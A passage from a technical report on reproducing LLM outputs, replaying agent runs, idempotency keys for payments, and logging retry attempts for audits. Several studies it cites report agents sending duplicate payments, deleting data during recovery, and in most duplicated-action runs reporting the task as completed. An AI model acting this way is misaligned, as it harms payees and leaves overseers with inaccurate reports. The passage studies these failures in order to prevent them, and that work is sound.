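| vLLM with FlashAttention 3 | Gemma 3 4B | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
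| vLLM with Triton | Gemma 3 4B | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang with FlashAttention 3 | Gemma 3 4B | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang with Triton | Gemma 3 4B | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

The modes worked well for Llama and badly for Gemma. Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, so vLLM's developers had not promised that it would work. A difference in the logits also doesn't always change the text. But someone who turned the mode on for Gemma and assumed that reruns would match could mistake a rounding difference for a hardware fault. The results for cached prompts are particularly important because the start of the prompt will often still be in the cache when a call is rerun soon afterwards.

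Qin and colleagues also built their own server, Vosti, and used automated provers to show that scheduling, batching and caching cannot change its logits. They call inference deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and the same starting sampler state produce outputs that agree at every position both have reached. The definition does not cover accuracy. Vosti matched on all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Its proof relies on some unproved parts, including the compiler that turns the kernels into GPU code. Vosti is faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than SGLang's.

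A seeded output can also change when other requests in the batch use different sampling settings. Xin and colleagues tested seeded sampling in SGLang's deterministic mode and found that outputs stayed the same when every request in the batch used temperature sampling. When one other request used greedy decoding or top-p, a setting that excludes improbable tokens, the seeded output changed in all 20 tests. A retry loop can easily create this mixture if it generates answers at a temperature of 0.7 and runs a judge at temperature 0 on the same server. Until SGLang fixes this, it would be safer to run the judge on a separate server.

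A team should therefore test the exact model and settings it plans to use. SGLang includes a test that sends the same prompt 50 times in batches of different sizes and counts the distinct outputs. Even if all 50 outputs are identical, up to 5.8% of runs could still differ, by the formula for zero events. Xin and colleagues use a more sensitive test, which compares the exact probabilities of the first 16 tokens and so detects changes too small to alter the text. Their 26 cases also vary the other requests in the batch, the tested request's position in it and the amount of cached text. SGLang's ordinary mode failed 9 of these cases on the Llama model and 5 on the Qwen model, while its deterministic mode passed them all.

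### What repeatability costs

Published costs vary widely because they come from different models, GPUs and traffic.

| Source | Test | Cost compared with the ordinary mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | Early vLLM version, Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| LMSYS, September 2025 | SGLang, Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 24% to 46% more time, 34% on average |
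| Gond and colleagues, January 2026 | SGLang, Llama 3.1 8B | 24% to 36% less throughput |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | SGLang, Llama 3.1 8B, one GPU, chat requests | 39% to 49% higher median response time |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | SGLang, larger Llama and Qwen models, four GPUs | 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per output token |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | vLLM, the same larger models | 2.8 to 10.3 times as long per output token |
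| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Detent, the same larger models | 1.01 to 1.22 times as long per output token |

Thinking Machines Lab had done little to optimize its version, which took 55 seconds before an improvement to the attention kernel. The LMSYS figures cover the two fastest of SGLang's three attention kernels.

The highest ratios in the table exaggerate the slowdown for a server with enough capacity. At heavy loads, the slower mode couldn't keep up with incoming requests, so the queue kept growing and waiting time made up much of the delay. Xin and colleagues therefore also ran each system below its own limit. In the two cases they report, the deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long per token as Detent.

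When response time is unimportant, the slowdown can be much smaller. For Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU, Xin and colleagues' ratios imply that SGLang's deterministic mode now loses about 17% of throughput on chat requests and 14% on long documents. Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of their workloads, even when every request had to be repeatable, but SGLang has since improved. By the newer ratios, LLM-42 is about 6% faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on chat requests if 2% of them have to be repeatable, and about 5% slower if 5% do. On long documents, LLM-42 is still slightly faster when half of the requests have to be repeatable.

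The comparison comes from competitors, Xin and colleagues, who had to adapt LLM-42 to the newer SGLang. Their adapted version ran within about 1% of the official version's speed. They disclose that it had failed the offline comparison they set in advance, which they replaced after seeing the data. Their explanation is plausible, because the original comparison measured each version against its own deterministic mode, and that mode had become 1.76 times as fast. An independent test would be more convincing.

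Detent's speed depends on accurate tuning. When Xin and colleagues applied settings tuned for one type of traffic to another, Detent took up to 4.2 times as long as it did with the best settings. New settings can also change the outputs, so an operator who retunes Detent has to record the old values to be able to recompute earlier results. The user also has to use a special programming language to describe how the server chooses kernels. For a small system, the built-in mode of SGLang or vLLM is simpler.

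### How much outputs drift without these measures

Xin and colleagues ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through SGLang's ordinary mode at three levels of load, with greedy decoding. For the Qwen model, the text changed with the load on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. For Llama, the text changed on 484 and the final answer on 16. Accuracy barely changed, ranging from 93.7% to 94.0% for Qwen. Someone comparing average scores could ignore these changes, but they are a serious problem for an auditor who has to explain a particular answer.

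Reasoning models write much longer texts, so their outputs have more opportunities to diverge. Yuan and colleagues found that changing the number of GPUs, the type of GPU, and the batch size shifted a small reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9% and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens. They measured that accuracy difference on AIME 2024, which has only 30 competition problems, so a few changed answers are enough to produce it.

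Financial tasks have produced even larger differences between models. In November 2025, researchers reported 480 runs of five models on three regulated financial tasks. At temperature 0, Granite-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave consistent outputs in every run, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in only 12.5% of its runs (95% interval 3.5% to 36.0%). Database queries stayed the same even at temperature 0.2, but answers based on retrieved documents drifted by 25% to 75%.

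The researchers concluded that larger models are less consistent. The data don't establish this, because the models also ran on different services, which may have used different kernels and batch sizes. Each combination of model, task and temperature had only 16 runs, and 16 matching outputs are compatible with a true rate of differing outputs of up to 17%.

Zhou and colleagues isolated one cause more carefully by changing only tensor parallelism, the number of GPUs that share each matrix calculation. Three small models extracted information from 100 made-up reports of suspicious financial activity, using greedy decoding in vLLM. Outputs were identical across ten runs on any fixed number of GPUs, but 15% to 18% of them differed between one GPU and four.

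Many of these differences were harmless. For Qwen2.5-7B, the outputs from one and four GPUs scored 0.99 out of 1 for similarity of meaning, but InternLM2.5's outputs scored 0.88. The extracted names and other entities had an overlap of 0.96 to 0.99, so some reports yielded different entities depending on the number of GPUs. All three models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and large commercial models may behave differently.

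### What to pin

To recompute a result, a team must keep everything in the boundary condition fixed or be able to restore it. The table lists what this requires for a single model call. Tool calls need separate treatment because they can change the outside world.

| Item | What to keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact files and their number format | Different weights or formats give different logits |
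| Tokenizer | The version and the template that formats the prompt | The same text can turn into different tokens |
| Kernels and server program | Versions, attention kernel, deterministic setting and any tuned values | They determine the order of addition |
| Drivers and numerical libraries | Versions | An update can change low-level arithmetic |
| Hardware type | The GPU model | Batch-invariant kernels can give different results on different GPU types |
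| Parallel layout | The number of GPUs and how they share the work | Zhou and colleagues found different outputs on one and four GPUs |
| Sampling | Temperature, other sampling settings and the seed | They determine which token the program picks |
| Prompt and context | The complete text sent, including retrieved documents in their original order | A later search may return other documents or another order |

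Changing how a model is split across GPUs can change the result because each GPU calculates part of a sum and the server then adds the parts. The order of addition doesn't matter with two GPUs, since a + b equals b + a even with rounding, but it does with four, so the server has to use a fixed order. This makes results repeatable on four GPUs but doesn't make them match the results from one. Xin and colleagues cite a set of kernels called TBIK that produces the same result for different numbers of GPUs.

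Low-precision formats can make a call's output depend on the rest of the batch again. Some servers compress numbers to 8 bits using a scale based on the largest value in the whole batch. Another user's request can then change the scale for everyone, and fixing the order of addition does not prevent this. Xin and colleagues say that repeatable 8-bit serving needs either a separate scale for each token or scales set in advance.

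Hardware is probably the hardest item to keep for long. A company that wants to recompute a decision after five years needs the same type of GPU and drivers that work with it. Otherwise it has to rely on the stored output.

A customer of a hosted service controls only the last two rows of the table, and sometimes not all of those. OpenAI honors a seed only on a best-effort basis, but it returns a configuration fingerprint that is worth storing. Joshi and colleagues warn that vendors can put a new version of a model behind an existing name, so the name alone doesn't reliably identify the version. A second call to such a service with the same seed is best treated as a new sample that may match the first.

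### Keeping the variation visible

*Stochastic CHAOS* argues that pursuing identical outputs hides variation worth measuring, including more than rare dangerous replies. Joshi and colleagues claim that testing a model on one greedy output per prompt overstates how reliably it handles reworded instructions and hides abilities that appear as models grow. They also argue that requiring identical outputs rules out methods that sample several lines of reasoning and combine the answers, and lets any successful attack work every time it is repeated.

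A server with recorded seeds can still draw many samples. SGLang's documentation shows one prompt sent with five seeds, 42 to 46, to get five different but reproducible responses. A method that combines several lines of reasoning can use all five, and if one is dangerous, engineers can regenerate it and study it.

The variation that batch-invariant kernels remove is also a poor measure of a model's uncertainty. Rounding differences are far too small to reverse a 0.7 to 0.3 preference on the smudged invoice, so they would never reveal the chance of a misreading. In the Feynman test, the 992 to 8 split shows how often the server's load changed the result of a near-tie, but the model may have given the two continuations nearly equal probabilities.

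Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction. They want the variation in a model's outputs to reflect its uncertainty, not numerical noise, and batch-invariant kernels also help with this. Joshi and colleagues' concern about repeatable attacks is justified if a server uses one known seed for everyone, because an attacker who finds a prompt that works can rely on it working again. Using a random seed for each request prevents this, and the operator can still repeat a call if the server stored its seed.

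Their strongest argument against making identical outputs the default is the cost. Gond and colleagues likewise say that many tasks do not need exact repeatability. For a retry path, the extra cost is easiest to justify when failures are expensive and someone will investigate them.

A single default seed also causes a measurement problem. If a server uses the seed 42 for every invoice, similar pages may receive the same random choices, so errors that look independent could have a common cause. The failure-rate formulas assume independent draws and would then be misleading. A retry loop should choose a new random seed for each attempt and store it before making the call, so that a record exists even if the server crashes during the reply.

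## Recomputing a run with many steps and outside effects

An AI agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and carries out the actions the model chooses, such as searching a database or sending a payment. Rerunning an agent rarely reproduces the original run and can repeat actions that should happen only once.

### Why an agent's run is hard to repeat

Each model output becomes part of the next input, so an early difference can change everything after it. If each call has an independent 98% chance of returning its original output when its input is unchanged, a run of 20 calls has a 67% chance (0.98^20) of repeating in full. After the first difference, the agent may call different tools or take more steps, so later steps may have no counterpart in the original run.

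Tools can also return different data when a run is recomputed. A query for a supplier's balance returns today's balance, which may differ from the one the agent saw last week. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that when an agent calls its tools again, a different result can come from the agent's behavior or from changed tool responses.

Some actions cannot be undone. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) sorts agents' actions into seven classes, partly by whether the system can reverse them. The system can restore an overwritten database entry if the old value is recoverable, but a sent email or a commitment to a vendor involves someone outside its control.

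### Rebuilding a run from its event history

Durable-execution systems avoid repeating these steps by recording their results. The developer separates the control code, which decides what happens next, from operations with unpredictable results, such as model calls, database queries and payments. The system writes each result to an append-only event history. If the program stops, the system reruns the control code from the beginning, using the recorded results instead of repeating the operations. The control code must be deterministic so that the same results lead it back to the point where it stopped, and the run can continue from there.

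Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* shows how one such system handles a pizza order. The control code, which Temporal calls a workflow, adds up the prices, looks up the distance to the customer, waits 30 minutes, sends a bill and returns a confirmation. The lookup and the bill are "activities", Temporal's name for operations that interact with the outside world. For each activity, the wait and the final return, the workflow sends a command to Temporal's server, which records the resulting events. Adding up the prices needs no command, because the code can do it again.

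If the machine running the workflow crashes, the server waits for a timeout, 10 seconds by default, and schedules the work again. A machine then fetches the event history and reruns the code with the original input. During this replay, Temporal matches each command against the history instead of carrying it out. If the history records that the billing step was completed, the customer isn't billed again. Once the code passes the last recorded event, its commands take effect again.

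This comparison also detects when the replayed code diverges from the original run. In another of Temporal's examples, a workflow draws a random number, waits four hours if the number is at least 50, and then runs a report. The original run draws 84 and starts a timer. The replay draws 14, skips the timer and schedules the report. The code produces the command ScheduleActivityTask where StartTimer is needed to match the history, so the replay cannot continue. By default, Temporal treats this as a temporary failure and keeps retrying, which gives developers time to fix the code.

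The comparison would miss a change in a random number that didn't affect the commands. If the replay had drawn 60, the code would have started the timer as before and continued with a different number in memory. A successful replay therefore shows that the commands matched, but not that every value inside the program did.

Editing the code can also cause a divergence. *Workflow Non-deterministic errors*, from the documentation for Cadence, a similar system, describes a developer who deletes a one-hour wait while a workflow is still waiting. On replay, the new code produces fewer decisions than the history contains. Temporal's *Develop code that durably executes* recommends a test that replays earlier histories with the current code to find such incompatibilities. Mistral AI documents the same mechanism for its own workflows, in which reading the clock or drawing a random number belongs in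 an activity.

Model calls also belong in activities, so random sampling doesn't prevent replay. *LogAct* (2026) objects that durable workflows assume a predefined sequence of steps and way to undo them, while an agent chooses its steps as it goes. The first part of the objection seems answerable, because a loop that requests an action from the model, carries it out and repeats is deterministic once the answers come from the history. The lack of a predefined undo is a more serious problem, since replaying a history doesn't reverse a payment.

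Some systems also save checkpoints, copies of the state from which a run can resume. LangGraph, for example, continues an interrupted run from its last checkpoint, according to *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026). Checkpoints can save time, but replaying a whole history is often fast enough. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) measured this on 433 coding conversations with 39,870 events in total. Saving an event took a median of 0.20 milliseconds and rebuilding a conversation's state took 4.1 milliseconds, while a model call typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. The median conversation needed 380 KB of storage.

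### Three operations called replay

Strictly, replay means rerunning a program with its recorded model and tool outputs. In products, the word can also mean calling the model again from a checkpoint, or branching, which is continuing from a recorded point with something changed.

| Operation | What runs again | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the state from recorded outputs | The control code | The recorded outputs lead this code to this state | Whether the outputs were right, or the model would produce them again |
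| Calling the model again from a checkpoint | The model, and usually the later steps | How often the model makes the same choice in this situation | Why the original draw differed, unless the call is repeatable |
| Branching with changed inputs | The changed part and the later steps | What the change does in this recorded situation | What it would do in other situations |

When an agent's report fails a check, an engineer can rebuild the state to see what the model had in its context when it wrote the report. Calling the model 20 times from that point gives an estimate of the failure rate. Branching shows whether a new prompt or a corrected tool would have helped. The repeated calls and branching can both trigger new actions, so they should run against a test copy of any tool that spends money or deletes data.

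Product labels don't always make clear which operation runs. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes five replay modes in an open-source recorder for agents, three of which rerun nothing. The "exact" mode reports only whether the run has a fixed software environment and a seed on every call. The "mocked" mode reruns the program with recorded results. *Good to Go* (2026) uses "deterministic replay" to mean repeating a recorded series of tool calls with new values and no model.

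Replay also needs a rule for requests that are missing from the record. If the software calls the live model without warning, the result mixes old and new outputs. Bernstein, a program that coordinates agents, instead aborts the run by default, according to its documentation, *Deterministic LLM replay (hermetic by default)*. It looks up each recorded response by the model, prompt, provider, temperature and maximum length, so a change in any of these counts as a missing recording. The lookup ignores the seed and top-p, so a change in either would go unnoticed.

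Bernstein returns the responses to identical requests in their original order, which is essential for replaying a retry loop. A loop that accepted its third sample sent the same prompt three times, so the replay has to return the two rejected outputs before the accepted one. If the software stored only one response per prompt, it would return either the accepted output on the first attempt or a rejected output every time. NovaFabric's mocked mode also stops if a recorded response is left unused, which would happen if the replayed program made fewer attempts than the original.

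### Testing a fix against a recorded run

Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, use branching to turn past incidents into tests. In one incident, a customer wanted to sell about $1,000 of stock, but the agent passed 1,000 to the trading tool as the number of shares, so the tool sold about $190,000 worth. The test takes the model's original request from the record, runs it through a new version of the tool that limits the size of a trade, and then makes the next model call live. The new version blocks the sale. If the test also reused the tool's recorded result, it would show the bad sale whether or not the fix worked.

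The researchers built six incidents. The faulty code failed their tests every time, and the corrected code passed every time. They then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, such as replacing one comparison with another, and the tests detected 51 of them. Tests that replaced every step with its recorded result detected none. Of the 141 undetected changes, 110 made no difference on the recorded input, and the other 31 changed details such as a status label but still blocked the action. A test built from one recorded incident therefore seems to check only a small part of a tool.

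Recording added 23 microseconds per step, and 20 repetitions of the full replay produced no divergence. However, all six incidents used a deterministic program in place of the model. The result shows that replay works on short, simple runs, but does not show how often it would fail for real agents with loops, retries and parallel calls.

Recording overhead is hard to measure with a real model because call times vary widely. An evaluation of the recorder that Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), found an average slowdown of 3.2%, with a 95% interval from a 10.5% speedup to a 16.9% slowdown. It also reports that the recorder captured 100% of model and tool calls, but calculates this from the recorder's own files, which would not show a call the recorder missed entirely.

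### Replaying policy decisions without the model

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) reports a replay test with no mismatches in 7,500 actions. In the system it describes, the model can only propose an action with a justification, such as shutting down a server because its memory is full. A separate program checks the proposal against fixed policies and the justification against the server's actual state, and carries out the action if both checks pass.

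For each step t, the system stores the entry

C_t = (i_t, J_t, E_t, a_t, H(c_t), H(C_{t−1})),

where i_t is the proposal, J_t the justification, E_t the decision and a_t the executed action. The function H computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but from which nobody can recover the data. H(c_t) is the hash of the context used for the decision, and H(C_{t−1}) links the entry to the previous one.

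He and Yu ran 7,500 harmless proposals for simulated cloud operations. A script then reconstructed the executed action in every case from the stored entries. It started from the recorded proposals and never called the model, so the test covers the policy decisions but not the model's reasoning. He and Yu treat the model as random, able to make different proposals in the same situation.

Even for policy decisions, the 7,500 matches are weaker evidence than the number may suggest. Each entry already contains the executed action, so a script could return the right answer by reading it. To make the decision again, the script would need the context, but the entry holds only a hash of it. He and Yu do not explain where the script got the context, so it is unclear how much the script recalculated. They also left out the 2,500 unsafe proposals that the system rejected, although an auditor may want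 to reconstruct refusals too. If a payment agent used this system, such a replay could help confirm that policy allowed a payment of 500.00, but not that the model had read 500.00 correctly from the invoice.

### An invoice paid twice

For example, an agent reads an invoice for 500.00, pays the supplier and writes a report for the accounts department. A check compares the report with the payment record. The report gives the amount as 50.00, so the check rejects it. The event history now contains:

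| Event | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Run started with the invoice file |
| 2 | Model output: pay the supplier 500.00 |
| 3 | Payment request prepared: 500.00, key "INV-2071-payment" |
| 4 | Payment completed, with the provider's reference number |
| 5 | Model output: report giving 50.00 |
| 6 | Check rejected the report |

If the retry loop covers the whole run, it reads the invoice again, sends another 500.00 and then writes a new report. The new report may describe the second payment correctly and pass the check, even though the supplier has now received 1,000.00. The second reading might also give 473.00, and a program that searches for identical amounts would then miss the duplicate payment.

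A checkpoint after event 4 prevents this. The system restores the completed payment from the history and has the model generate only a new report, which becomes event 7. The rejected report stays in the history. In general, a retry should start after the last completed action that the system must not repeat.

The checkpoint doesn't help if the program crashes after the provider makes the payment but before the system writes event 4. *L3M* (2026) points out that causing an outside effect and recording its result are separate operations, so a crash can happen between them. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends writing the request to the log before the tool runs and, after a crash, marking any call without a result "outcome unknown, check before repeating". Without event 3, the restarted program would have no record of a possible payment.

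An idempotency key solves this problem. It is an identifier that makes a repeated request take effect only once. The system creates the key before the first request, stores it in event 3 and sends the same key with any retry. If the provider has already made the payment, it returns the original result instead of paying again. If the original request never arrived, the provider makes the payment now, so the supplier receives 500.00 once in either case.

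### Creating and keeping the key

The key has to identify the intended payment, not the attempt. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent, the type of action, its details and a time period. This works if the system stores the key and reuses it. If it recomputes the key after a restart, a misread amount or a new time period produces a different key, and the provider pays again. With the key "INV-2071-payment", a second request for 473.00 would have the same key as the first but a different amount. Some payment providers, including Stripe, reject such a request, so the system can hand the case to a person.

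Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, examined 30 harmful recoveries by agents in AppWorld, a set of simulated consumer apps. Keys based only on an action's content would have matched every harmful change in only 14 to 18 of these cases, depending on which details went into the key. In 30 runs, they would also have matched changes that the task required. For example, an agent that had emptied a shopping cart needed to add the same product again, which looks identical to an accidental repeat.

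Letting the model assign the key is also unreliable. In a pilot with 17 runs, Trofimov and Novikov asked a small model to label its own operations. When the model rewrote its code, it gave the same operation a new identifier, and there was no detectable reduction in harm. The pilot tested only one model and one prompt, so others might do better, but ordinary code can assign and store the key without this risk.

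Keys also expire. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that stores them for 24 hours by default. If a payment request times out at 5 p.m. on Friday and someone restarts the run at 9 a.m. on Monday, the same key could trigger a second payment. According to *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026), a draft internet standard for idempotency keys lets each server set the period and doesn't explain how a client should keep its retries within it. A team therefore has to compare its longest possible delay with the provider's limit and, before any retry after that limit, look up whether the payment went through.

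Some interfaces make the key optional. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found that one checkout protocol requires a key in its ordinary web interface but not in its version for MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools. In the paper's formal model, repeating a request without a key can repeat both the payment and the order.

### How often recoveries cause harm

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 tests of agents using simulated services such as billing and email. When a service carried out a request but its reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of cases, because they usually checked before trying again. When the original request was merely delayed, they repeated the action in 56% of cases. The agents checked, found nothing, and sent a second request, and then both requests took effect.

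Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem if the delay has no known limit. Suppose an agent always finishes the task within time T when its first request is lost. To do this, it must send a second request within that time. Now suppose the first request is instead delayed by longer than T plus the time a change takes to become visible. Until the agent sends the second request, everything it can observe is the same in both cases, so it sends the second request here too, and both requests take effect.

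Waiting before checking helps if the delay has a short, known limit. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds gave the right number of actions in 99% of cases. With delays between 40 seconds and 2 hours, waiting up to an hour gave the right number in 84% of cases, while using a program to attach a key to every action did so in 94%. Across all the faults that Li compared, making keys available reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%, even without that program. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

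An agent's own report is a poor way to find duplicates, because in 90% of the runs with a duplicated action, the agent reported the task as completed. A final check should count the payments in the provider's records.

Trofimov and Novikov studied errors that arose naturally in agent-written code, focusing on cases where the code failed after some of its changes had taken effect. Of 143 such cases with a clear outcome, 30 led to a harmful recovery. Weighted to represent the full collection of runs, the rate was 24.6%, with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 34.4%. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action, while the rest deleted data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. An idempotency key can't prevent a mistake that happens for the first time. One small model accounts for 77 of the 143 cases, and nearly all of the cases involve a simulated shopping app, so the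 rate may not apply to stronger models or other work.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) deliberately caused crashes and repeated requests to test how much each safeguard contributes. In 200 cases, the simpler systems repeated an action 117 times, while a system with an action log, idempotency keys and a procedure for checking the outcome after a crash never did. With the checking procedure switched off, the system still repeated no actions, but it could not determine what had happened in any of 100 crashes that followed a completed action.

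This is consistent with Li's proof that it is always enough to resend a request with the same key until the service confirms it, because Xu's system reports an unfinished action as ambiguous instead of sending it again. Besides having a key, a system must either resend the request with that key or ask the service what happened.

Xu's full system handled actions at only about a seventh of the rate of the simplest one. It also does not mark an action as finished unless it can save the evidence, so faults in writing that evidence left 75 of 100 cases unresolved. For a payment, such a delay is usually better than an unrecorded or repeated transfer. A database search changes nothing, so the system can simply run it again.

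## Recording attempts so that a decision can be reconstructed

A system that retries after a failed check picks one output from several. If it saves only the accepted output, someone who later has to explain the decision cannot tell whether the check rejected any earlier outputs, how many it rejected, or why.

### What the attempt number reveals

In the earlier mixture of easy and hard invoices, 3.7% of the outputs accepted on the first attempt were wrong. The same formulas give 67% for outputs accepted on the seventh attempt, because almost all the invoices remaining by then are hard. If a company allows seven attempts and keeps only the accepted outputs, an auditor has to treat each one as having a 10.4% chance of being wrong, although most are much less likely to be wrong and some are far more likely.

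An auditor can also use the attempt number to decide which outputs to examine. Out of 1,000 invoices, this loop accepts about 932 outputs, and 97 of them are wrong. About 93 of the 932 come from a third or later attempt, and 53 of those are wrong. A clerk who compared only these 93 with the scanned pages would find more than half of the errors. A random selection of 93 accepted outputs would contain about 10 errors.

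The attempt number provides this information only because some invoices are harder than others. A falling acceptance rate shows that difficulty varies, as described earlier, but a team can see the decline only if the log includes attempt numbers.

Scientists have the same problem when they report only the analysis that reached significance. If a treatment has no effect, a test at the usual 5% level will still find an effect 5% of the time. Someone who runs 20 independent analyses has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one false positive. The published analysis may contain no mistakes, and a colleague who reruns it will get the same p-value, but it misleads readers because the other 19 are missing. Similarly, an auditor can recompute an accepted output from its seed, get an exact match, and learn nothing about the outputs that failed.

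Scientists register their rules before they see the data, and the wording has to be precise. Khurdi required a "pooled" miss rate above 0.5 for the models held back until the final test, which could be read two ways. Counting each model-task pair equally gave 0.575, but weighting the pairs by their number of damaging runs gave 0.494. Khurdi used the first reading and disclosed the second. Similarly, a retry policy of "up to three attempts" leaves open whether a dropped connection counts as an attempt.

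### What four projects kept

Khurdi also searched the software behind that study for places where it caught, retried or dropped an error, and found 76 in 22 files. Of these, 24 were silent. The worst repeated an entire run up to five times after any error and kept only the last attempt, which Khurdi calls "exactly hidden resampling".

In one group of 16 runs by a Mistral model, ten runs caused damage, and nine of those ten also ended in an error. A system that reran every run with an error could have replaced those nine with new runs and hidden the damage. Khurdi changed the software to allow only one attempt. In batches collected before the change, a repeated run would have put the run counter out of step with the folders and stopped the program with an error. This happened to two runs, which Khurdi set aside.

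A second retry remains in the program that sends requests to the model, which tries up to three times and keeps no record of individual attempts. Khurdi argues that this does not bias the damage rates, because the retry is part of the system under test and a run that uses up all three attempts appears in the data as an error. This is reasonable for a rate but less satisfactory for anyone who has to explain a particular run, because every retry draws a new sample and the record doesn't show which runs included a retry.

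*PosterHarness* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a scientific paper into a poster. An image model designs the poster with labeled blank boxes, and ordinary code then pastes the paper's figures into them. Each generation produces two candidate designs. A second model scores them for overall quality, artistry, information density and correct use of the blank boxes. If a design scores too low, the system adds the criticism to the prompt and tries again, for up to two rounds.

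In the results table, PosterHarness and an older system, Paper2Poster, each have 12 accepted posters for 12 papers, so these figures alone don't distinguish their reliability. PosterHarness also keeps a run manifest, a file that lists every attempt, the number of retries and the type of each failure. Wang and colleagues used these files to work out what blocked acceptance: the shape of the boxes, their contents, the critic's scores and unsuitable visible text. PosterHarness took an average of 28 minutes per poster, compared with 10.5 for Paper2Poster, and retries probably account for part of the difference.

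The selection also matters for the paper's main comparison. A judge model preferred the PosterHarness poster in 20 of 24 comparisons, but those posters had already passed a critic that scored quality and artistry. If the judge and the critic have similar preferences, some of the advantage comes from the selection. Scores for the first designs would help show how much, but according to the paper, the folder of generated images holds the designs that passed the critic. An outsider can count the rejections but may not be able to see the rejected designs.

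Rejections can also explain a gap in a dataset. For *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) had a language model write 12,536 imaginary agent runs for training detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads. A program checked the structure of each candidate and requested a new one if the check failed. The researchers divided the work into 30 jobs, each with a quota. A job stopped when it had reached its quota or had rejected three times that many candidates.

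With a quota of 300, for example, a job would stop after 900 rejections, so it could fill its quota only if about a quarter of the candidates passed. If the record held only the accepted runs, a job that stopped early would look like one with a smaller quota. Pinjari and Saint-Germain kept rejection statistics for every job and used them to explain the size of every category, including one anomaly. Fixing the stopping rule in advance also prevented them from continuing with a difficult category until it looked acceptable.

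The rejection counts cannot show faults in the runs that passed. The program checked that the labels followed the right pattern, but not that they were correct. One accepted run is labelled "direct harm", although its attack is the first step of a data theft.

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return*, kept the most complete record of the four. They asked each of two hosted models for four programs per task on 32 tasks, or 128 programs per model, and did not repeat any request. Each reply had to include at least three tests of its own program. A screen accepted the program if it had the right structure and ran its own tests without failing. The researchers then ran a much larger set of independent tests on every program they could recover, including the rejected ones.

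For one model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the screen accepted 80 of 128 programs, and 4 of those (5%) failed the independent tests. It rejected the other 48, but 43 of them would have passed. By this measure, the screen rejected 36% of the 119 good programs and accepted 4 of the 9 bad ones, reducing the error rate only from 7% to 5%. The 5% figure alone would make the screen seem more effective than it was. Nine bad programs are too few to estimate the false acceptance rate precisely (the 95% interval runs from 14% to 79%), but the screen clearly rejected many good programs.

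Usami and colleagues still had the rejected programs as well as the 80 accepted ones, so they could also find one cause of the rejections. The prompt had not specified a name for the program's file, so some of the tests tried to load a file that did not exist. When the researchers supplied the missing names, the screen accepted 20 of the rejected programs, all of which passed the independent tests.

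The order of the attempts also matters. On a second set of 32 tasks, the same change let through 14 more good programs and one bad one for this model. In 4 of the 24 possible orders of the four samples, a system that returns the first accepted program would have lost one solved task, because the bad program would have come before a good one.

### Does discarding invalid outputs bias a result?

Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UnpredictaBench*, claim that their retries did not affect what they measured. They tested whether language models can produce random values with a given distribution, such as the number of failed components in an inspection. For each of 448 problems, they collected 100 outputs and compared them with 10,000 values from the true distribution using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A model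 fails a problem if the p-value is below 0.0001, which by the usual approximation means a gap of more than about 0.22.

The software discards an invalid output and asks again, up to five times. According to the paper's appendix, an output is invalid if it is malformed, empty, a refusal or "outside the admissible support", meaning a value the true distribution can never produce. The researchers say that because they keep only valid samples, "retries do not bias the distributional metrics".

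Suppose a model produces the value x with probability P(x), and the software keeps it with probability v(x). The share of x among the kept outputs is then

P(x)v(x) / Σ P(y)v(y),

where the sum covers every value y that the model can produce. This equals P(x) only if the software is equally likely to keep every value. Retrying after a dropped connection usually meets this condition. Discarding impossible values does not, because v is 0 for those values and above 0 for others.

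For example, a model asked to imitate a fair coin by answering 0 or 1 might answer 0 in 30% of draws, 1 in 30% and 2 in 40%. After the software discards every 2, the remaining answers are half 0 and half 1, so the model passes. With all its answers included, only 60% are 1 or less, when 100% should be, so the gap is 0.4 and the model fails. The published score therefore describes the model together with the filter. That score may be what a user wants if the finished product will have the same filter, but it overstates what the model can do alone.

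The effect may be visible in the results. Llama-3.2-1B had both the highest score (59.09%) and the highest retry rate in a category of 30 real-world tasks. It retried at least once on 68.6% of calls and averaged 4.28 attempts per valid output. If every call were equally likely to fail, a 68.6% failure rate would mean about 3.2 attempts, so the failures were probably concentrated in certain tasks.

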